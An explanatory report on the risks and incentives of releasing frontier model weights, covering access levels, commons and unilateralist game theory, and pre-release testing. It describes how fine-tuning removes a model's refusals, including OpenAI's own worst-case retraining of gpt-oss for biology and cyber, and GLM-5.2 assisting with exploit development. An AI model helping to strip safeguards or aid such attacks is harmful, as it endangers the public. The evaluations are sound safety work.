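# Releasing the weights of frontier AI models: shared risk, balance of power, and misuse in biology and cybersecurity

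## What changes when a model's weights are released

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Users can reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. By late 2026, companies in China and the United States had published the weights of models only a few months behind the best closed ones. People disagree sharply about whether developers should publish the weights of frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their day.

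The weights matter so much because they are the expensive part of the system. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The rest of the system is a comparatively short program that runs a user's text through the weights to produce an answer. Copying the weights costs about as much as copying any other very large file.

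### From hosted service to open source

Release is a matter of degree. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access:

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully closed | Nothing; the developer keeps the model to itself | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted application | Use the model inside one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from their own software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
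| API with fine-tuning | Also give the model further training, through the developer's service | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also study how the developer trained it, within a licence | BLOOM |
| Fully open | Use, change and share all of it freely | OLMo, Pythia |

A developer can also widen access in stages. Zhang (2026) recounts in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because of its cybersecurity abilities and offered it through a restricted programme instead. The developer can reverse any of these stages while the model stays on the developer's machines.

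Most downloadable models are not open source, although people often call them that. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) supplies the information about training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. Outsiders who have only the weights can use and alter a model, but they can't rebuild it or check what it was trained on.

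The missing data hardly matters for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run and modify the model. Licences also restrain misuse less than one might hope. DeepSeek's licence allows nearly anything. Moonshot AI and Meta attach conditions to their recent models, such as a separate agreement for companies that earn more than $20 million selling access to them, and Meta adds rules on acceptable use. Lambert notes that courts have tested little of this. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point to the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

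### The controls that end with release

When a developer hosts a model, every request passes through computers that the developer controls, and most of its power over misuse comes from this. It can monitor requests and look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. It can block dangerous questions and answers, usually by having a second, smaller model check them, and it can ban accounts. If somebody finds a trick that gets past the safeguards, a single patch to the service protects against it everywhere. If the model turns out to be more dangerous than the tests suggested, the developer can withdraw it.

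On a downloader's own machine, the request never reaches the developer:

- **Monitoring** stops, because the developer no longer sees any requests.
- **Filters** become optional. The developer can publish one next to the weights, and a careful company will install it. Someone planning an attack will leave it out.
- **Bans** have nothing to act on, since there are no accounts.
- **A patch** turns into a new version that people may or may not download, and the old version goes on working.
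- **Withdrawal** shrinks to taking down the official copy. Bengio and colleagues think this does deter many casual users when download sites cooperate, but a motivated person can get the file from anyone who kept it.

Released weights retain the behavior that training gave them, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests, but further training can weaken that as well. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the loss of the other controls as permanent. This is because weights are data, and every copy is complete and works without the developer's permission or a connection to its servers.

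Companies that host a model after its weights are released have some control over its use. Many companies rent out open-weight models to customers who don't want to run them themselves, and seven offered Meta's Muse Spark Open on the day of its release in October 2026. Each can monitor its own customers and ban them. But a banned customer can try another company, or rent a server and load the weights onto it, so these controls are a much weaker barrier than those of a developer that has the only copy of the weights.

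A closed model's controls last only as long as its weights stay secret. Bengio and colleagues doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers, although they knew of no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. They also note that attackers can study an open-weight model at leisure to find weaknesses that similar closed models share.

A developer that underestimates a model can correct the error the same day if it hosts the model, but can only warn people if it has published the weights. Holding back the weights keeps the option of releasing them later, but everyone who would have benefited has to wait.

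### What a downloader still needs

The first obstacle to running a downloaded model is memory, because a computer has to hold all the weights within quick reach. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page for the strongest open-weight model of early December 2026, lists the model's size as 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes each, a common level of precision, the weights take up 5.6 terabytes. Compressing them to half a byte each cuts that to 1.4 terabytes but may reduce the model's quality. The graphics card in a good home computer holds a few dozen gigabytes at most.

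The largest models need data-centre equipment, but not necessarily much of it. The chip maker AMD ran the preceding version, Kimi K3, on eight of its data-centre processors. Serving many users at once takes far more. Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more such chips, according to the cloud company Northflank, and has published no minimum.

A determined individual can already run smaller models. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion of them to produce each token (a word or part of a word). The machine must store all the weights, but reading so few at each step keeps the speed tolerable on modest hardware. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it running on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. However, models small enough to run on desktop computers are weaker. Amazon (2026),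 which competes with both models' developers, tested Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same tasks. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Muse Spark Open scored 56.6% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding test, they scored 5.1% and 63.3%.

Software and skill are smaller obstacles. Free programs load the weights and answer requests, and Moonshot's page lists the few commands needed to start them. For long tasks, the user needs another program that lets the model open files, run commands and check its own results. The quality of that program significantly affects what the model achieves. Fine-tuning a very large model is harder than running it and takes more memory.

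Most individuals who want to run the largest models privately can't, but a company, a government agency or a criminal group can rent a suitable server and find an engineer to set it up. Most people who download the weights don't want to cause harm. The concern is the few who do, and the more capable of them are likely to be organised.

### What openness is good for

The most obvious benefit is privacy. A hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending its records to an outside company. Nobody outside can change or discontinue its copy either, whereas the developer of a hosted model decides when to update or retire it. When Amazon released the weights of its model Ergo in December 2026, it cited customers' wish for this kind of control as one reason.

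Open models also tend to be cheap. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, cost $12.50 per task at its developer's advertised price, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, cost $0.28. Openness can't explain the whole difference, since a company could sell a closed model just as cheaply. But when any company may host the same weights, none can charge much more than its computing costs for long.

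Releasing weights also allows uses that no large developer would bother to serve. For instance, Singapore's national AI programme built SEA-LION v4, a model for the languages of Southeast Asia, on Alibaba's Qwen model, as People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态* (2026) reports. Training a model from scratch would have cost far more.

With the weights, outside scientists can look at what happens inside a model, alter parts of it, and repeat an experiment a year later on exactly the same model. Hosted services rarely allow this, and scientists who can only send questions to a model see only its answers. AISI says that some of its safety research depends on access to weights. Lambert adds the political argument that many supporters of open models don't trust any small group of companies to hold such a powerful technology alone.

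Few people in the debate deny these benefits. Anthropic was the most prominent company to stay out of the 2026 campaign for open weights, but Dario Amodei, who runs it, wrote in the company's statement that July that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He agreed that they widen access and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. The remaining dispute is over models that have dangerous capabilities or might soon have them.

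### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024 that people judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds beyond that of existing models and tools. A list of the harmful things a model can help with isn't enough to decide whether to release it, because other models or a search engine may help just as much.

Suppose a new open-weight model writes convincing scam emails. If a dozen free models already write them equally well, scammers gain almost nothing from one more, and the marginal risk is close to zero even though the emails do real damage. But if only one closed model could write them before, and its developer caught most of the scammers who tried, the release would add a great deal of risk.

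The idea is sound but hard to apply. People have to agree on a baseline for the comparison, which Zhang observes is often difficult. The baseline also shifts, because each release becomes part of what people "could already do" when the next one is judged. Twenty releases in a row might each add an acceptable amount of risk, yet the total could be more than anyone would have approved in one step. Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases can accumulate in this way.

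### Who releases open-weight models in late 2026

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any open-weight model on a general index of capability. Raschka (2026) estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it was about three months behind the closed models. Its main Chinese rivals are Zhipu's GLM-5.3, DeepSeek's V4 models and Alibaba's Qwen family.

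American developers began releasing competitive open-weight models again only that autumn. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, and Amazon's Ergo replaced it as the leading American open-weight model on 1 December. Other Western open-weight models include Beam, from the newer company Reflection; Nvidia's Nemotron models; and Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. In mid-October, Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, counted more than twenty Chinese open-weight models that would have beaten the best Western one without the new releases from Meta and Reflection. OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some smaller models but not those of their strongest ones. Anthropic offers its Claude models only as a service.

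The release of model weights became a public dispute in July 2026. That month, Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration considered acting against open models. Dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter urging the government not to restrict such models. Anthropic refused to sign, and critics accused it of using safety to protect its business.

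Much of that argument concerned China and commercial advantage, but beneath it was a disagreement about what happens when many developers independently release increasingly capable models. One possibility is a stable balance, in which defenders equip themselves as fast as attackers do and harm stays at a level that societies can live with. Another is a race to the bottom, in which each developer drops costly precautions because its rivals have dropped theirs, and everyone ends up with more risk than any of them would have chosen.

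## The commons argument: private gain and shared risk

The main reason to expect a race to the bottom is an argument about shared resources. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes a pasture open to all herdsmen. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the money from selling it, a gain of nearly 1 in Hardin's units. The extra grazing also does about 1 unit of damage, but he bears only a fraction of it because all the herdsmen share it. Adding an animal is therefore profitable for each herdsman, and they keep adding animals until the grass fails. Each may foresee this, but any herdsman who holds back alone still loses.

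In the passage headed *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, Hardin credits the idea to an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. He extends it to the oceans, where maritime nations were fishing one species after another towards extinction.

Hardin also applied the argument to pollution, where people put something harmful into the commons instead of taking something out. A factory owner dumps waste because cleaning it would cost more than the owner's share of the damage. Releasing model weights is more like pollution than grazing, because a developer that publishes weights takes nothing away from other developers but exposes everyone to any risk the weights create.

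### From the pasture to model weights

A developer can gain from release in several ways, some of which Bostrom (2017) lists in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. A company can give away software to raise demand for something else it sells, such as support. Openness also helps it hire, because talented researchers like to work where outsiders can see what they do. A release may also undercut a rival that charges for a similar product, or make the developer's design the standard that other companies build on.

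Most of the harm from misuse of a released model falls on people other than its developer. If criminals use the model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients suffer most of the damage. The developer may lose some customers or face a lawsuit, but investigators would first have to work out which model the criminals used, without any account records to check. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so once the damage exceeds that amount, the company's share of it shrinks as the damage grows.

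The shared resource is public safety, which includes time for defenders to prepare. They have that time while only a few closed models have a given dangerous ability. Releasing the weights of a model with that ability makes it available to everyone and ends the preparation time for all defenders at once.

The decision rule is then simple. If a developer gains *g* from release, the total harm is *H*, and the developer bears a share *s* of the harm, it releases when

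*g* > *s* × *H*.

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) defines a private lab's objective in much the same way, as its profit minus the part of the harm it takes into account. For the public, the right comparison would be between the whole harm and all the benefits, including those to people other than the developer.

The same reasoning applies to precautions. Suppose a developer could spend 4 to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, cutting the expected harm from 100 to 40. If the developer bears 5% of the harm, the work would save it only 3, so it skips the work even though spending 4 would reduce the total expected harm by 60.

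### Five labs and one release

Suppose that five labs can each build a model with some new dangerous ability, and that each would gain 3 by releasing the weights. The first release does harm of 100, because from then on anyone can have the ability. Later releases at the same level add no harm. Each lab's result depends on its share of the harm and on what the others do:

| | No other lab releases | Another lab releases |
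| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab bearing 2% releases | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Lab bearing 2% holds back | 0 | −2 |
| Lab bearing 5% releases | 3 − 5 = −2 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| Lab bearing 5% holds back | 0 | −5 |

A lab that bears 2% of the harm does better by releasing, whatever the other labs do. A lab that bears 5% won't release first, because it would gain 3 and lose 5. But once another lab has released, it loses the 5 whether or not it releases too, so it does better to release and gain the 3.

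Now suppose that four of the labs each bear 5% of the harm and the fifth bears 2%. The fifth lab releases and the other four follow. The fifth ends up 1 ahead, each of the four ends up 2 behind, and the rest of the world loses 78. In total, everyone is 85 worse off than if no lab had released. The four labs would all have preferred that no lab release, but none of them could ensure that alone.

If each of the five labs bears only 2% of the losses, every lab ends up 1 ahead and the rest of the world loses 90. This is less like Hardin's pasture, where herdsmen have a reason to agree on limits because overgrazing ruins them. The labs have no such reason, so any pressure to stop releasing weights has to come from outside the industry.

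The comparison with fishing also fails in an important way. Suppose five boats are overfishing and each does 20 units of damage in a season. If four stay in harbour, the damage falls from 100 to 20, and the fish they spared are still in the sea. But if four labs hold back and the fifth releases its model's weights, the harm is 100, the same as if all five had released. Partial restraint therefore helps the fishery but makes no difference in the five-lab example, where the outcome depends entirely on the least cautious lab.

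The example exaggerates this, and a lab that releases second can't assume that its release adds no harm. The second model may be cheaper to run than the first or have weaker safeguards. If the first needs data-centre equipment, a later model with the same abilities that ran on a desktop computer would reach many more people.

### "Others will release anyway"

Developers and their supporters often answer worries about release by pointing to other developers. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) makes a version of this argument about countries. Because Chinese companies already lead in open-weight models, Hedlin urges the United States to make safer ones a national priority rather than cede the field to China.

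The claim that others will release can be self-fulfilling. Suppose five labs each bear 5% of the harm. If each expects the others to hold back, they all hold back and each ends up with 0. If each expects some other lab to release, they all release and each ends up with −2. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that no lab can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The labs' interests are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on what they expect each other to do.

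A lab might conclude that it should release even if it thinks each of its rivals is very likely to hold back. Its decision changes the amount of harm only if nobody else releases. If *q* is the chance of that, the lab compares a certain gain of 3 with an expected loss of 5*q*, and it releases when *q* is below 60%. With four rivals that decide independently, *q* drops below 60% once each rival's chance of releasing exceeds about 12%.

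Hardin described a similar loss of restraint in a later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*. People who ignore the common interest gain an advantage over those who respect it, and some of the restrained people then notice they are losing and give up their restraint too. By this time, Hardin had narrowed his claim to an "unmanaged" commons, which allowed for the many communities, studied by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, that manage shared resources well.

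Labs can also influence what their rivals release. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, Dario Amodei argued that Chinese companies had come within a few months of the American frontier partly through distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If that is right, a rival's ability to release a dangerous model depends partly on how well the leading labs guard their own services. Rivals can also build directly on a published model, which makes their work easier.

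Hedlin's proposal avoids some of these problems because it calls for *safer* models. A company choosing a model for customer service may well prefer one with better safeguards. But someone planning an attack can choose the least safe model available, and a safer alternative doesn't remove that model from the internet. The proposal could raise the average safety of the models in use without doing much to prevent the worst uses.

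### What a delay is worth

The release date matters even when someone else is certain to release eventually. Alexander (2026), in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of the best open-weight models and that this gap has held for several years. For cyber capabilities, Hedlin cites AISI's estimate of four to seven months. Alexander doubts that open release of frontier models can last, but sees no need for a ban now, partly because the gap limits the danger.

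Suppose six months of preparation would let defenders cut the harm in the five-lab example from 100 to 70. If a lab could release now and its nearest rival is six months behind, waiting saves the public 30, even if the rival releases as soon as it can. That is ten times what the lab gains from its release.

Waiting six months avoids 30 in harm, but the lab gets little of that benefit. It saves 1.5 if it bears 5% of the harm and 0.6 if it bears 2%. If the gain from release depends on being early, the lab could easily lose more than that by waiting. The commons problem therefore applies to when a lab releases a model as well as whether it does.

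A delay also helps only if defenders use it. They need to have the model, or at least know what is coming, and they need the staff to act on it. Commey warns that withholding a model may delay ordinary defenders longer than it delays skilled attackers, who have other ways of getting one.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a lab that first chooses a release policy, and a defender and an attacker who then compete using the capabilities the policy gives them. The lab's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a penalty for delaying the release, so it would weigh delay roughly as the public would want. The commons argument is that real labs give little weight to the defender's losses.

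### Which labs open their models

In the five-lab example every lab had the same gain, but real labs differ. Game theorists have tried to work out which labs benefit most from openness. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a research race in which each lab cares only about how far it is ahead of or behind its best competitor.

A lab that opens its model makes some progress because outsiders fix bugs, suggest improvements and think better of the company. Its competitors also make some progress because they can study the model and build on it. Given what the other labs are doing, a lab opens its model if it would gain more than its best competitor's position would improve. The best competitor may be a different lab after the release than before it.

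Suppose three labs have positions of 100, 95 and 80, and opening a model advances the lab that releases it by 4. If the leader opens its model, the second lab gains 6 by learning from it. The leader's margin would shrink from 5 to 3, so the leader keeps its model closed. If the third lab opens its model, the leader learns little from it and gains only 1. The third lab's gap to the leader would shrink from 20 to 17, so the third lab opens its model.

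Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that when every lab is closed, the weaker labs have the most reason to break ranks. Other economic models point the same way, although they start from different assumptions:

- *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) finds that a bigger quality lead over the available open models favours staying closed.
- Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, look at a developer and a company that adapts its model for a special purpose. A strong model earns enough from subscriptions and licences to stay closed. A weak one needs the other company's improvements, which openness makes cheaper.

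This matches the pattern of late 2026 fairly well, since the strongest models are closed and most of the best open-weight models come from companies trying to catch up.

In Mladenovic and colleagues' model, labs lose nothing when the public is harmed, and social welfare is measured as the labs' total scientific progress. The model can therefore help predict which labs will release their weights, but it isn't a basis for judging whether they should. It does make the commons argument more worrying, because restraint fails if a single capable lab releases, and there will usually be a lab that is behind and has something to gain by releasing.

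These incentives are partly reassuring, because they are strongest for labs that are behind, and those labs have less capable models to release. If a trailing lab takes the lead, its reasons for openness weaken. The incentives therefore favour releasing dangerous abilities some months after they first appear, even though nobody planned the delay. The harm then depends on what defenders have done in those months.

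### The unilateralist's curse

The argument so far has assumed that labs are selfish, but Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that good intentions aren't enough to avoid the problem. They consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take some action alone. Each person honestly estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, and some of the estimates are wrong. A harmful action will happen if just one person mistakenly judges it to be beneficial.

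If *N* labs each have a chance *p* of wrongly judging a release safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With ten labs and a 10% chance of error each, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With twenty labs it is 88%. A majority vote among the labs would almost always give the right answer, but there is no vote, so the most optimistic lab decides for everyone. As Bostrom and colleagues note, the problem is worse when nobody can reverse the action, and nobody can reverse the publication of weights.

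One of their historical examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many landowners could have done this in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting and remarked that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The 65% figure assumes that the labs' errors are independent. If all ten labs rely on the same tests, they will tend to miss the same dangers, and the chance of a mistaken release is closer to 10% than to 65%. But a lab that would profit from release is probably more than 10% likely to persuade itself wrongly that release is safe. The formula shows how fast the risk can grow with the number of labs, but nobody has measured *p*.

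Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The labs could share their evidence before deciding. Each could also demand a larger margin of safety, because its decision matters only if all the others have decided against release. In one version of their model, a person acting alone should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero, but with four people, each should require an estimate at least one standard deviation above zero. The labs could also put the decision to a vote or hand it to an institution. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias, because one person's errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic.

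Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the most serious objection, which is that historically, many people who did something their peers opposed turned out to be right. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most others with access to them presumably thought it wrong to do so. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession to argue that unilateral action has done more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by saying that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that a strong habit of deference to authority may once have held back too many good initiatives, so that the curse happened to correct for it.

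It is unclear whether anything similar holds AI developers back. The leading labs have a strong reason not to release their weights, because they earn money from them. This probably prevents some releases that would have been good for the public. But the incentive is much weaker for labs that are behind, and a release by any one of them is enough to create the shared risk.

### Harmless weights are a public good

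Supporters of open models are right to point out a gap in the commons argument. Grazing wears out a pasture, but a million people can download the same weights and leave just as much for the next person. Bostrom (2017) makes the same point about software and knowledge of algorithms, and concludes that the short-term effects of openness in AI are mostly good. The companies that signed the July 2026 letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* claim a further benefit, crediting open-source software with creating "a shared foundation of knowledge" on which later engineers could build.

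A public good is something that anyone can have and that people can use without depleting it. Companies tend to supply too little of such goods, for the same reason that they pollute too much. The five-lab example left out any benefit to the public. Suppose that the first release does harm of 100 as before, but also brings other people benefits of 150. Release is now the right choice. A lab that bears 5% of the harm and receives none of those benefits still refuses to go first, because its own gain of 3 is less than its share of the harm, which is 5. Commey argues similarly that a real company that earns its income from restricted access, and doesn't count what defenders lose by it, may restrict its model more than the public would want.

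The mismatch between private and public interests can lead to too much release or too little, depending on how the total harm compares with the total benefit. Neither can be worked out from the commons argument alone, so someone has to estimate both for each model, based on its abilities.

In Hardin's pasture, the arrangement could work for centuries as long as the herd was well below the number the land could support, and an extra cow harmed nobody. Releasing the weights of a harmless model likewise adds no shared risk. It is hard to tell how capable a model must be before its release does add risk, and to notice in time when models reach that point.

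### Can openness slow a race?

A less familiar objection is that openness may remove a reason to race. If labs cut corners to get ahead, and openness makes it impossible to get ahead, they may slow down. Gan (2026) develops this idea mathematically in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

In Gan's model, several labs are working towards AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Faster progress usually raises the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out every lab, because it leaves less time for safety research. Reaching the goal earlier also improves a lab's odds of winning a large commercial prize. A racing lab gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only its share of the added danger, or one third if there are three labs.

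Gan measures the pull of the race by how much safety a lab demands in return for one more month of delay. The measure of danger is the cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risk. A racing lab accepts another month only if this lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate (how much less a lab values a reward that comes a month later), *κ* measures how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With Gan's numbers for three labs, this comes to about 0.083. If one rule set the pace for all of them, the requirement would be only *r*, or 0.0025.

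The racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they take 69 months, and the chance is 6%. If a single lab adopts the slower pace alone, its two rivals slow down somewhat and the chance falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the common rule would achieve. One lab's restraint reduces the risk here because each lab adds its own danger, just as each boat in a fishery adds to overfishing.

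Gan then supposes that every lab publishes all its findings about capabilities at once. Two things change:

- **The prize** no longer rewards speed. All the labs work from the same shared knowledge and arrive together, so each has an equal chance of winning.
- **The danger** no longer falls mainly on others. A lab's research now advances the whole group by a fraction, and it brings the lab's own arrival forward by only that fraction as well. The benefit has shrunk in the same proportion as the lab's share of the danger, so the lab weighs the two as a common rule would.

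The labs therefore slow to the same pace as under the common rule, without being ordered to. This result shows that openness doesn't have to intensify a race.

The numbers are less reliable than the mechanism. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is set at 25%, a common rule lowers it to 4%. In the main case, the coordinated labs nearly stop this research, spending only 0.06% of their computing power on it, partly because they earn nothing from customers along the way and so lose little by waiting.

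Gan also lists conditions that the real world doesn't meet. If a lab publishes its findings late, it gets a head start. Labs can also keep some research private. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, would read the findings too.

More importantly, Gan's result is about publishing findings, not weights. A finding, such as a better way to train a model, is useful mainly to the few organisations with enough computing power to train one. Weights are useful to anyone who can run them, including people who would never train a model. Labs could share either without the other. The catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of control over AI, so the model doesn't include misuse by people who download weights. An increase in misuse could offset some or all of the benefit of a slower race.

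Bostrom (2017) was less hopeful about how openness affects racing. He expected openness about safety methods and goals to help, but thought that openness about code and science, and possibly about capabilities, could narrow the gap between competitors. A lab can pause for safety tests when it has a comfortable lead, but may lose the race by pausing if its rivals are only a week behind. In favour of openness, Bostrom notes that it might also prevent a small group from monopolising the benefits of AI.

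The two analyses can be reconciled. Under complete and immediate sharing, no lab can get ahead, so labs have no reason to race. Under partial sharing, the labs are close together and each can still win, which is the situation that worried Bostrom. Bostrom also distinguishes a rule that makes everyone more open from one developer's decision to be more open. A general rule might reduce investment in research, because companies could no longer profit from keeping their ideas to themselves. One developer's openness is more likely to speed up progress, since the others can use its work and still keep their own secrets. In late 2026, companies release weights individually, usually when they are behind the leaders, who publish neither their weights nor most of their findings. This is much closer to the situation that worried Bostrom than to the one in which Gan's labs slow down.

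## What developers do before a release, and whether safeguards last

If the commons argument is right, companies that publish weights should spend little on precautions and drop the expensive ones as their rivals catch up. The releases of 2025 and 2026 test this prediction only roughly, because few companies can build such models and outsiders know mainly what those companies chose to disclose.

Since a summit in Seoul in May 2024, many large developers have published frontier safety policies, which commit them to certain measures if a model crosses a threshold of dangerous ability. Zhang reports that nearly all of these policies cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that it is unclear whether developers would keep these commitments under pressure. When a closed model crosses a threshold, its developer can limit access to verified customers. A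 company that plans to publish weights has to act before the release, by changing the model, waiting or not publishing at all.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, after years of keeping its language models closed. Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated the danger by sending the finished model harmful requests and counting the refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this method tests only the released version, which a determined attacker can train further. Their team at OpenAI therefore did this extra training itself before the release and measured how dangerous the model became.

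The team imagined an attacker who had skilled engineers, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. As this attacker might, they trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and then to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and gave it a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. They used the same training methods as for OpenAI's own reasoning models, so few outsiders could have done better at the time.

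The team compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models that anyone could already download, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level of danger in its safety policy, so if the retrained gpt-oss stayed below o3, it would also be below High. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

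The training removed nearly all refusals without lowering general ability. It also made the model better at biology, but not by enough to overtake o3:

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
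| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Working out why an experiment failed | Worse | Clearly better |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with the team. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser. It did worse than human experts at correcting laboratory protocols.

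In cybersecurity, too, the retrained model scored below o3, which OpenAI considered well short of the High level. The tests included professional contest problems and five simulated computer networks. Wallace and colleagues expected a security professional to solve most of the problems and break into all of the networks, so they took a poor score as strong evidence that a model lacked important skills. They concluded that the release might add slightly to biological risk but wouldn't advance the frontier, and OpenAI released the model.

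The comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because the team retrained only its own model, and Kimi K2 or DeepSeek R1-0528 might also have become more dangerous with the same retraining. But the comparison made OpenAI's decision depend on what its rivals had already released. This is a version of the argument that others will release anyway, and it is better than the usual one because OpenAI tested its rivals' models. Releasing gpt-oss still raised the baseline for later comparisons.

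The results were reassuring, so nobody learned what OpenAI would have done if they had been alarming. The results also measured the danger only as of August 2025. People will keep finding better ways to train and use models, and they could apply these to the gpt-oss weights, which will still be available.

Testing gets harder as models improve. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't confidently rule out its model Claude Opus 4.6 helping a moderately well-funded state build weapons of mass destruction. This uncertainty matters more for an open-weight model, because its developer can't tighten the safeguards after release.

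Zhang recommends that developers specify the attacker they have in mind, including the attacker's skills, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. A model that adds nothing for a government laboratory might still help a small group a great deal. OpenAI described the attacker in its test unusually clearly, which makes the test's limits easier to see. The test covered a well-funded, skilled attacker using 2025 methods, and only two kinds of harm.

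### Z.ai's change of approach

Zhipu (known outside China as Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it soon afterwards and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber abilities similar to those of a closed model from four months earlier (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

GLM-5.2's safeguards were weak. It refused none of the tasks that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave it in offensive cybersecurity and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI found that the model would help people develop ways of exploiting software flaws, and that it blocked some sensitive biology questions, but fewer than American models did. The results probably differ because the two organisations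 used different questions. Refusing such tasks isn't always right, because security staff and biologists have good reasons to ask for the same help. Even so, GLM-5.2 is the best evidence in this period for a race to the bottom, because a company close to the frontier published a model with strong cyber abilities and did little to stop it from helping attackers.

Two months later, Z.ai was more careful. On 14 August 2026, it announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that Z.ai offered to scan open-source software for bugs with a GLM model. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people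 used or modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

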